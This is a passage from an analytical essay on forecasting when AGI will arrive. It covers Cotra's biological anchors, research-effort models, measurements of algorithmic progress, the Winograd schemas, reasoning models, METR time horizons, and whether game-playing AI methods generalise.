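Mathematicians can state a conjecture such as Fermat's last theorem and recognise a proof of it. Nobody can state AI's missing ideas, and researchers may not realise that an idea was one of them until years after someone has had it. This suggests that the missing ideas will take longer than 117 years to find. However, AI researchers have far more money than mathematicians and can test a rough idea on a computer within days, which suggests a much shorter wait.

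The rate in mathematics may be changing in ways that data ending in 2020 cannot reflect. Scientific American has described how language models help mathematicians with problems posed by Paul Erdős, mostly by finding and combining existing results. In at least two cases, a model solved an open problem with an original, valid proof and little human input.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, as the writer Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors*. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much computation it would take to reach human-level AI without the missing ideas, rather than trying to count those ideas.

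"TAI" stands for transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, defined it in *Forecasting transformative AI* as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". He had in mind systems that could automate scientific research, so TAI is close to AGI but not the same thing.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes the two parts of her forecast. She first estimated how much computation developers would need to train a transformative system with the network designs of 2020. She then used forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when they would be able to get that much.

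To estimate the requirement, she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, and another was the computation performed by the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history. Davidson, who borrowed both, put them at about 10^24 and 10^41 operations. A third used the size of the human genome.

Cotra gave most weight to the other three, which assume that a transformative system would run on roughly as much computation as a brain and learn as neural networks do. She used this formula:

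training computation = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of operations the system performs for each second of its experience, and she put it at about 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14. KP^α is the number of training examples, with K and α taken from experiments on how much more training data larger networks need. H, which she called the effective horizon, is the length of each example in seconds, or how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well.

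H, the length of each training example in seconds, was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A system learning to predict the next word finds out almost at once whether it was right, but one learning to run a company might have to wait years. With about 10^15 examples of one second each, the formula gives 10^16 × 1 × 10^15, or 10^31 operations. If each example lasts 10^7 seconds, about four months, it gives 10^38. Cotra's median estimates for these three anchors covered roughly that range.

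In the forecast, new ideas reduce the amount of computation required. Suppose the methods of 2020 would need 10^35 operations, and better algorithms halve that number every three years. By 2050 they will have halved it ten times, to about 10^32. This applies Kurzweil's reasoning to software, and it depends on how steadily algorithms improve.

*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives Cotra's best guess as an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Her estimate for 2036 ranged from 2% under conservative assumptions to 45% under aggressive ones.

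The forecast depends on what *Timelines to Transformative AI* calls the scaling hypothesis, the view that known methods will produce AGI if developers scale them up enough. Larson would reject it. If AGI needs an idea that no amount of computation can replace, the computation required with 2020 methods is infinite. Cotra assigned a 10% probability to all six anchors being far too low, which is the only part of her model that allows for Larson's view. He would presumably put that probability close to 100%, so he and Cotra disagree about an input to the model rather than its arithmetic.

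### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that estimates of this kind have never worked. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, had estimated in 1988 that a brain does about ten trillion calculations a second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed on schedule but did not become intelligent. Yudkowsky argued that such estimates fail because brains and computer programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs can't be used to predict the amount the other needs, and the ratio between the two changes with every new method.

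Chess shows how much a change of method can matter. DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then the strongest conventional program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second, though it did much more calculation on each one. A forecaster who had used Stockfish to estimate how many positions per second a program would need to examine would have guessed about a thousand times too many.

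The lower of the two anchors that Davidson borrowed, the 10^24 operations of a human upbringing, has already failed if taken literally. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. Later models used far more than 10^24, and by most definitions they were not AGI.

Alexander reports the other side's reply that the same method, used years earlier, would also have given a date of about 2050. This answers the complaint that such forecasts always put AGI thirty years away. Yudkowsky was not persuaded. In Alexander's retelling, he expected that when AGI was two years away, somebody would still be publishing a biological estimate that put it thirty years away. A forecast date that stays the same is better than one that keeps receding, but it can still be wrong.

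Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms of the model but still found it useful for setting limits on the date of AGI. If developers find a way to build AGI that needs less computation than the one the model describes, they will probably adopt it, and AGI will come sooner than the model implies.

This is a good reply to someone who accepts that today's methods would work at a large enough scale but thinks that scale is centuries away. It does not answer Larson, because an inefficient method puts an upper limit on the scale needed only if the method works. Yudkowsky's objection does not help Larson much, since a change of method can bring AGI closer as easily as it can delay it.

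In 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think it more likely that training on short examples would be enough. Her framework showed which assumption had changed, but she still had to choose the value of H by judgement.

### What happens if growth slows

Davidson's higher estimates assume that discoveries depend on effort and not just on time. He based this on a standard economic model of research, in which technology, A, improves at the rate

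dA/dt = δLA^φ

L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how earlier progress affects later work. In the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while the rate of technological improvement stayed roughly constant, which suggests that φ is below 1. In that case A is proportional to a fixed power of all research done to date. Davidson therefore gave every 1% increase in that total the same unknown chance of producing AGI, whether the increase takes a month or a decade.

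He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general, so AI had more chances to succeed each year than a typical field. If the number of AI researchers stopped growing, their total work would still increase, but its growth rate would fall from 11% a year to about 5% after ten years and about 3% after twenty. The yearly chance of AGI would fall in proportion, even before counting the extra failures as evidence that AGI is difficult.

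Computation may matter more, because it has grown much faster. Suppose the computation used in the largest training run doubles twice a year, and each doubling has a 1.5% chance of producing AGI. The chance of AGI within ten years is then about 26%. If growth slows to one doubling every two years, the chance is about 7%.

In 2025 Benjamin Todd, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that growth in computing and AI research staff will probably run into limits around 2030. Training runs cannot take a growing share of the world's money, chips and electricity forever. If he is right, AGI is more likely to arrive in the next few years than in an equally long period afterwards, and forecasters should become more doubtful if it has not arrived by the end of 2031.

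The date of the slowdown is uncertain, and forecasters have underestimated growth before. In 2021, Davidson cautiously assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. AI systems that can do research might also keep the total growing after companies run out of people to hire.

The argument matters less if ideas come from thinking and not from spending, as McCarthy believed. When Davidson measured progress in calendar years, a slowdown in computing had no effect on the estimated chance of AGI. When he used increases in the largest training run instead, an end to growth would have meant no further chance of AGI, even if people kept having new ideas. Neither extreme is believable, so there is good reason to combine the measures, as he did.

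### Whether the models only restate their assumptions

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong post that explains Davidson's model, called the model "useless". He could accept roughly describing research as a series of attempts, but he saw no clear-cut first attempt at AGI, no sensible way to give it a probability, and no reason for that probability to govern all later attempts.

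Davidson's formula doesn't require a literal first attempt. It is equivalent to a spread of beliefs about how many years the whole project will take, and people can hold such beliefs without dividing the work into attempts. The complaint about the number itself is much harder to answer. If the starting guess, p, is 1/300 and seventy years have passed without success, the chance for next year is 1/370, and 300 of that 370 comes from the guess. Davidson said openly that he had set several of his inputs by intuition.

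The formula is still useful for checking whether a person's beliefs are consistent. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance in the next ten years, based only on the record since 1956, needs a starting probability of about 1/920. She must think that a well-informed person in 1956 should have given AGI an even chance of taking more than nine centuries. She may have good reasons for that, but she can't rely on the seventy years of failure, because they barely change a starting probability that low.

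The formula is also a problem for optimists. Even with Laplace's 50% chance of success in the first year, which is far too high, it gives only about a 12% chance for the next ten years after seventy years of failure. A forecaster who gives 50% for those ten years must be relying on something else, such as faster growth in computing, a later starting date for serious work on AGI, or evidence that recent systems are close to it.

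Davidson suggested testing the method by listing the inventions that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century, applying the model to each and checking whether its probabilities matched what happened. He left this test for future research.

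## How much recent AI progress came from new ideas

Larson's main example of a missing concept was the commonsense component he thought a machine would need to understand ordinary language. Machines became much better at language around the time his book appeared, so his example tests his argument unusually directly.

### The Winograd schemas

One of the tests Larson pointed to was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed around 2010. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes its history. Each question contains an ambiguous pronoun, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." The program has to say what is too large. If "small" replaces "large", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The program sees only one sentence of each pair, picked at random,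 so a simple trick such as choosing the nearer noun gets half the answers right on average. Levesque thought a program could get close to 100% only by using common sense.

At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance. In May 2019 a program scored 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and in November another scored 90.1%, more than a year before Larson's book came out. People scored about 92% in one study of these sentences and 86.5% in another, though Kocijan and colleagues call the second result anomalously low. The successful programs were language models with no special component for common sense. Developers had trained them on a great deal of ordinary text and then on problems like those in the test.

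Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped build the test, do not think these scores show common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of them in 2011 that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and bring nobody closer to understanding language. Other researchers later collected about 44,000 similar problems and filtered out many that a statistical program could solve too easily. A language model soon scored 91.2% on this harder set, compared with 94% for people. But successful programs apparently could not pick out the correct explanation for an answer when researchers tested them on this.

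Scaling may have supplied what Larson thought would need a new concept. If so, networks can learn a kind of common sense from text without anyone having to describe it first. Larson came close to accepting that scaling was enough for conversation. In 2023, after ChatGPT had surprised him, he told Moritz that he now expected dialogue so realistic that it was "almost like solving the Turing test".

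The other reading is that the programs still do not understand language and that the test was poor. In 2023, Larson gave self-driving cars as his own example, asking why none could yet drive everywhere if AI was so clever. Moritz suggested that roads keep producing odd situations that are missing from the training data. Larson wondered whether this was evidence against AGI altogether, but agreed that it was evidence against only one approach to AI.

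The people who made the test support the second reading, at least for the programs of 2019. But their evidence about explanations is older than ChatGPT, and current chatbots readily explain such answers. A good explanation may not prove understanding either, as a critic could reply, but that makes the missing concept hard to connect with forecasts, because most definitions of AGI describe what a system does. Under those definitions, a system that passed every test without understanding anything would still count as AGI.

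The Winograd result also does not show that scaling alone was enough, because the programs of 2019 both learned from more text than those of 2016 and used the transformer, which dates from 2017. To tell how much each contributed, researchers need a way to compare the gains from a better method with those from a bigger computer.

### Separating computation from better methods

Researchers usually compare methods by how much computation each needs to reach the same score. If a new method needs half as much as an old one, its compute-equivalent gain is 2, because switching to it helps as much as doubling the computation.

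Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used this idea to study 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They collected figures on how well each model predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They began with a known formula for the error, L, of a network with N parameters that has trained on D words or pieces of words:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

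E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the network and its training text grow. To allow for better methods, Ho and colleagues let the same N and D count for more in later years:

effective N = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of the model, Y₀ is a starting year, and α′ is the rate at which better methods make each parameter more useful. They treated D in the same way. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that predicted the scores of models they had held back. Most versions left out E, which they could not estimate precisely from their data.

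*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months. The uncertainty is large. The paper first gave a range of roughly 5 to 14 months, and the version in the NeurIPS conference proceedings gives 2 to 22 months. At the eight-month rate, better methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more computation. Over the same period, developers increased the computation they used about a millionfold.

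Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to the improvement in scores, averaging its effect over every possible order of adding the factors. They attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to bigger networks and more text, and 5 to 40% to better methods. Better methods accounted for only about 7% of the improvement between the earliest transformer of today's type in their data, from 2018, and GPT-3.

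They estimated that the transformer improved results as much as using 7.2 times more computation would have, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of the total gain from better methods (on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same), or nearly two years of progress. They added that this estimate could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of computation.

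These results are weak evidence about whether good ideas arrived steadily, because Ho and colleagues built a steady yearly rate into their formula. They checked five years for a change of pace and found a pronounced difference only at the start of 2017, with no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. Epoch AI, the research group where most of them worked, warns that the method can't reliably measure single innovations. It also can't separate better training methods from better training text, so any gain from paying people to clean up training data counts as "algorithmic progress" even if it involves no new concept.

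### Looking for the gains in the laboratory

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, swapped its components for older ones, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. Together with the change from the previous network design, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding published estimates for methods they had not tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

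Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they compared designs at different sizes. Before the transformer, most leading language models used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time and carry forward a compressed record of what came before. A transformer can compare any word in a passage directly with the others. The researchers trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating from these results, they estimated a 77-fold gain at the amount of computation used for training in 2017 and a 352-fold gain at the amount used in 2023.

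A small difference in how fast the two designs improve can produce such a growing gain. Suppose that as computation, C, increases, the older design's error falls in proportion to C^(−a) and the newer design's in proportion to C^(−b), not counting the error that no model can remove. The gain from switching then grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). If a were 0.06 and b were 0.08, for example, 10,000 times more computation would make the gain ten times larger. If a and b were equal, the gain would stay the same at every scale.

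Changing the balance between network size and training text also mattered more at large scale. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend extra computation mostly on bigger networks. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found, with a model called Chinchilla, that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the network. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for 2023 budgets break down as follows:

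| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of text and parameters | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other methods they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The total is still less than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The gap may be due to better data or methods they did not count, or to errors in the extrapolation, which runs from very small networks to budgets many thousands of times larger. Few researchers have tried to optimize large LSTMs, so careful tuning might also shrink the transformer's advantage.

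Gundlach and colleagues credit the transformer with 72% of the gain from better methods, and Ho and colleagues with about 20%. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each group treated scale. Ho and colleagues' formula gives the transformer nearly the same advantage at every scale, so any growth in that advantage shows up as general yearly progress, whereas Gundlach and colleagues credit that growth to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are a better guide to the effect of single ideas, but Ho and colleagues' data cover the full range of real models.

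### One idea and a steady trend

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare design changes. Other evidence is less clear. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 study by Grace, which found mostly incremental and fairly smooth improvement from year to year in chess, Go, physics simulations and other computing problems. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) agrees that the transformer's benefit depends on the amount of computation, but credits a large part of the progress in language models to methods that help at any scale, such as a better way of marking each word's position in a passage.

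A smooth trend can still come from ideas that arrive irregularly. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used for notable models has grown about fourfold each year. If the transformer's advantage grows with computation, that single idea from 2017 can produce further gains every year without any new ideas. They illustrate this with a series of increasingly large models of one modern type. The models' methods seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold.

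This evidence only partly supports either side. Kurzweil can point out that the trend still looked steady after an invention nobody foresaw, much as one would expect from his curves. But the steadiness may have come from rising budgets, so it is weak evidence that the next idea will arrive on time. Larson can point out that one design accounts for most of the measured gain in methods, and that nobody in 2012 could have described it. But ordinary research produced that design within five years.

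Important ideas are also hard to recognise when they appear, though Larson told Moritz that if somebody had found a way to combine machine learning with stored knowledge, it would have been "splashed all over the New York Times". Ho and colleagues note that older designs, including the LSTM, can be more efficient than the transformer at small scale, so a researcher with a small computer might have tried the transformer and given up on it. An idea that AGI needs may already be in print, looking unremarkable because nobody has tested it on a large enough machine. If so, the wait would depend on budgets and on luck in choosing what to test, rather than on invention.

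### Reasoning models

Neither study of methods covers reasoning models. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as using ten times more computation in the main stage of training, although reasoning models also cost more to run.

Whether this was a new concept is debatable. Researchers already knew that language models gave better answers when they wrote out intermediate steps, and developers had long used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs. By MacIntyre's test, combining the two is no more radically new than a flying machine. The people who suggested to Moritz that developers could combine a game-playing program with a model like GPT-4 had identified roughly the right components, but they had no way to know how well the combination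 would work.

Epoch AI has the best evidence on how the change affected the trend. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before, going from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the size of the speedup is uncertain too.

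Also, if the change did begin in April 2024, reasoning models cannot have caused all of it, because the first ones came out five months later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the question more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress, using only earlier data each time, and checking how well each curve predicted the performance of later models. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. But developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about the same time, and Epoch AI could not fully separate these causes.

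The analysts saw no acceleration on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, which is not how developers have recently been training them. The analysts had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may matter too.

The three measures that sped up rely mostly on mathematics and programming. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run a program to see if it works, so developers can easily reward a model for being right. Nobody can grade a business plan or a theory as quickly. An idea that speeds up progress only where answers are easy to check helps less towards AGI than one would expect from the overall score.

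OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Larson's own example of a predictable advance, in February 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, it scored about 138, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released ten weeks earlier, scored about 143. Models without the new training had been improving by about 6 points a year, so o1 was ahead by most of a year's progress. Larson was right that people could foresee the bigger model and that the more important advance would be something else.

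### What a forecaster would have missed

Suppose a forecaster in April 2024 could have used the index, which did not exist yet, and had assumed that the best score would keep rising at the old rate of 8 points a year. The best model at the time scored about 128, so she would have predicted about 144 for April 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released that month, scored about 162, a level she would not have expected until the middle of 2028.

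She would have been right that progress would continue, though many people expected language models to stall when developers ran short of text and computers. Larson told Moritz that at some point "the game is over" for bigger models and that the field would have to find a different path. The field found one by the following year. Because the new idea came so soon, a forecaster who expected a stall until somebody had one would have done worse than the one who extended the line. But neither could have known from the index that the pace was about to double, or that mathematics and programming would improve most.

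To measure progress, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was about four minutes for GPT-4 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

METR's estimate of how fast the horizon grows has changed a good deal. In 2025 it reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, used a revised set of tasks and reported doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In March METR lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

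A forecaster who started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon and assumed it would double every seven months would have expected about two and a half hours by late November 2025. METR measured more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, or a little over four if its later correction lowered that figure by the full 20%. The forecaster would have correctly expected exponential growth but underestimated its speed. To choose between the seven-month rate and a faster one, she would have had to judge whether reasoning models had permanently sped up the growth or only raised the time horizon once.

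That question is still open. Developers at first spent little on reinforcement learning, so they could increase that spending very quickly. Once it takes up a large share of their budgets, it can grow only as fast as the budgets, and progress may slow again. Growth in Epoch's index had not slowed by the summer of 2026.

### Why these measures have no finishing line

Neither Epoch's index nor METR's horizon shows how far away AGI is. A forum post, *General capability*, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The size of a point depends on how the analysts model the tests. For a mathematics index on a matching scale, for example, Epoch AI assumed that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

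1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Every extra unit of θ then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount. This is a sensible way to combine tests of different difficulty, but the analysts could have chosen a different formula that ranked the models in the same order and spaced them differently. A straight line on the index might then have been a curve.

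No score on the index corresponds to AGI, either. The index summarises the tests people have chosen to write, and developers train their models with many of those tests in mind. If AGI needs an ability that none of the tests measures, such as guessing the cause of something entirely new, the index could keep rising while models still lacked it.

METR's horizon uses a more natural unit, hours of work, which has meaning outside the test. But it still measures self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, and a model that fails half the time can't yet replace a person. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The leading models have already reached that limit, according to Globaia, a website that presents METR's series and lists a horizon of roughly 17 hours for April 2026.

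### Research by AI systems

So far, people have come up with the ideas behind these trends. If AI systems can also come up with new ideas, the supply of ideas will depend partly on the number of systems that developers can afford to run.

Some recent evidence comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that it had produced with an unreleased model, and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a claimed proof of one special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said that results without such a proof could contain errors.

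Checking a proof in Lean gives strong evidence that the theorem is true, but it can't establish whether the proof contains a new concept. Mathematicians settle many open problems by cleverly combining known methods. They will have to read the manuscripts to learn whether any contain a definition or method useful elsewhere, and that usually takes much longer than checking a proof.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the people who had written the papers rejected both results. One of the cases came out much the same with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Larson would expect this if machines are better at carrying out research than at having ideas, though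 two cases are little evidence.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, its AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but also said that the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. Faster progress does not necessarily come from new ideas, because much AI research consists of running experiments and fixing code.

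If AI systems learn to produce new concepts, a company could make more attempts at a hard problem by buying more computers. Forecasters could then use the price and supply of computing to estimate how many attempts researchers will make. They could not get that estimate from Kurzweil's hardware curves while only people had new ideas.

However, new ideas alone would not bring unlimited progress. Economists often model an AI system's capability as the quality of its methods multiplied by its training computation, so better methods always increase capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers an extreme case in which the available computation limits how much better methods can help. In that case, automated researchers could greatly improve methods but would not see the full benefit until they had more hardware. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that reality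 lies somewhere between these two cases.

Computation would also limit the search for ideas, because researchers may need very large experiments to see which ones work. A shortage of chips or electricity could then slow invention as well as scaling. Even if chips and electricity were plentiful, a forecaster who knew how many attempts AI systems would make each year would still have to guess how many attempts it will take to find the missing idea.

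## Whether success at games carries over to general intelligence

Larson accuses AGI forecasters of assuming that the successes of narrow AI, especially at games, will scale up to general intelligence. People can mean different things by this. A program that has mastered a game might become able to do other work, as if a chess program learned law by playing chess. This would be transfer, which means using an ability acquired in one task to do another. Or the program might only ever play chess, while the method that trained it also worked on mathematics or driving. Researchers might also discard both the program and the method and keep only a general lesson, such as that machines do better when they spend more time computing each answer.

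A method can carry over to new tasks even if a program's abilities do not, as when developers have to train a new program from the beginning for every task.

### Fruit flies and first steps

McCarthy defended research on games because of what it could teach. In 1974 he compared critics who wanted AI researchers to work on something important, such as government policy, to someone who asks a geneticist why he studies fruit flies when elephants matter more. Fruit flies are convenient to study because a thousand of them fit in a bottle and they produce a new generation within days. Chess was also convenient, because researchers could easily compare a program's play with a person's.

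Chess can help AI research only if programmers study how their programs play, and McCarthy had already complained that some only wanted to win and did not publish their methods. In 1997, after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, he wrote in *Science* that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the century breeding racing fruit flies. In 1974 he had guessed that the next big improvement would come from programs that recognised familiar patterns in parts of a position. Instead, Deep Blue won largely by examining about 200 million positions a second, which taught researchers little beyond chess.

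The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, thought researchers kept committing the first-step fallacy, which is to treat an early success as the first step on a continuous path to the goal. Dreyfus credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In a 2012 paper, he quoted his brother Stuart, who compared such claims to saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

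A monkey climbing a tree does get slightly closer to the moon, but it would be wrong to conclude that more climbing will get it there, because trees end. A critic who uses this comparison against AI research needs a similar reason to think that the research will stop progressing before it reaches general intelligence.

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described four fallacies, the first of which is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She thought the unexpected obstacle had always been common sense. Her examples of supposed first steps included Deep Blue and GPT-3. Later AI owes little to Deep Blue, but today's reasoning models descend fairly directly from GPT-3. The fallacy is a good reason to distrust inferences from early success, but it doesn't help identify which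 early successes will lead to further progress.

In *The End of Science?*, the closing chapter of his book, Larson calls applying deep learning to games "clearly a dead-end" for AGI. His reason is that deep learning works by induction (generalising from examples), which can never turn into abduction (guessing causes). He complains that companies spend heavily on deep learning for games and very little on finding a path to AGI, because new ideas are poor investments in the short run.

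If he is right about induction, neither the programs nor their training methods can lead to AGI by themselves. But besides using induction, the best game programs use the rules to work out what would follow from moves that nobody has played.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo uses neural networks to judge which moves look promising and who is likely to win from a given position. It then searches through sequences of promising moves and uses the networks to evaluate the positions they lead to. In the later versions, the network is also trained on the moves the search prefers. It gradually learns to predict the search's results without searching, which in turn improves later searches.

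DeepMind removed some human knowledge from each successor.

| Program | What it learned from | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | About 30 million positions from human games, then games against itself | The rules of Go and some hand-written descriptions of a position |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Games against itself | The rules of Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Games against itself at chess, shogi or Go | The rules of each game |
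| MuZero (2019) | Its own play at those games and 57 Atari video games | The screen or board, the available moves and the score |

MuZero did not need to be given the rules because it learned to predict what its search required: the reward for a move, the best replies and the likely result. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and set records on the Atari games, where it had no simulator to search with.

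So although the method became more general each time, each trained program still played only one game. DeepMind trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, starting each from random numbers. A Go network takes in a board of 19 by 19 points and assigns a probability to each point, so it cannot take in a chess position. The Atari games all use a screen and a joystick, but DeepMind still trained MuZero separately on each one. Training rewarded each network only for its score at one game, so nothing in the process favored learning that would carry over to another.

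### Changes that defeat strong programs

In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky and colleagues at the AI company Vicarious tested how well programs trained on a game could play it after small changes. They used a version of Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They trained the programs on the ordinary game with A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, then changed the game and allowed no further practice.

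When Kansky and colleagues moved the paddle slightly higher, the A3C programs averaged about 0.6 points a game, while a program they had designed themselves averaged about 41. With a new wall in the middle of the screen, the averages were about 10 and 35. These A3C averages include only the two best of five training runs. Kansky and colleagues' program had the advantage of receiving a list of objects instead of raw pixels, but an A3C program that also received information about the objects still averaged only about 11 with the raised paddle.

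The A3C programs had apparently learned which joystick movement went with which picture, without learning about paddles and balls as separate things. Vicarious was promoting a rival approach and may have chosen changes to the game that favored its own method. But Gamrian and Goldberg, at Bar-Ilan University, independently found that small visual changes to Breakout made a trained program fail completely. Adapting that program to the changed game took longer than training a new one.

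Part of the problem was that these programs had practised on a single layout. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI later built games that generate new levels at random, and found that programs trained on a few levels did badly on unfamiliar ones. In some of the games, programs needed about 10,000 practice levels before they played new levels as well as old ones. DeepMind's SIMA, announced in 2024, learned to follow instructions in nine commercial video games. On average, versions trained on eight of the games did nearly as well at the ninth as versions trained only on that game. Skills can therefore transfer between games if the training is varied enough, though transfer to office work would be a much larger step.

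Even a superhuman player can have a large gap in its understanding. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, using KataGo's network to predict the replies. This training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

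Ordinary amateurs could beat the opponent at Go, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones, then surrounding the ring while KataGo failed to defend it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games.

Wang and colleagues had first found a weaker attack that depended on a technicality in how computers score unfinished games. Go players reasonably objected that it hardly counted as Go, but the ring attack works in normal play.

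Attempts to fix this weakness have only partly succeeded. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences. Newly trained attackers won 91% of games against a version of KataGo whose developers had added examples of the ring attack to its training. They won 81% against a version that Tseng and colleagues had repeatedly trained against new attackers, and 78% against one built with a different kind of network.

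AlphaGo's victory seemed to show that a network could play well without the mechanism McCarthy thought a good Go program needed, or could learn that mechanism by itself. The attacks on KataGo suggest that such a network learns something that works on nearly every position people play but fails on certain shapes a beginner would understand. Forecasters therefore can't safely assume that a program with a superhuman score has the concepts a person would use to get it.

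### Search and reinforcement learning outside games

The methods behind game-playing programs have been used more widely than the programs themselves. DeepMind's AlphaProof treats mathematical proof as a game. The position is what remains to be proved, a move is one step of reasoning, and the program wins when Lean, the proof-checking language, accepts the proof. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into tens of millions of formal ones, then trained AlphaProof on them with a method derived from AlphaZero's.

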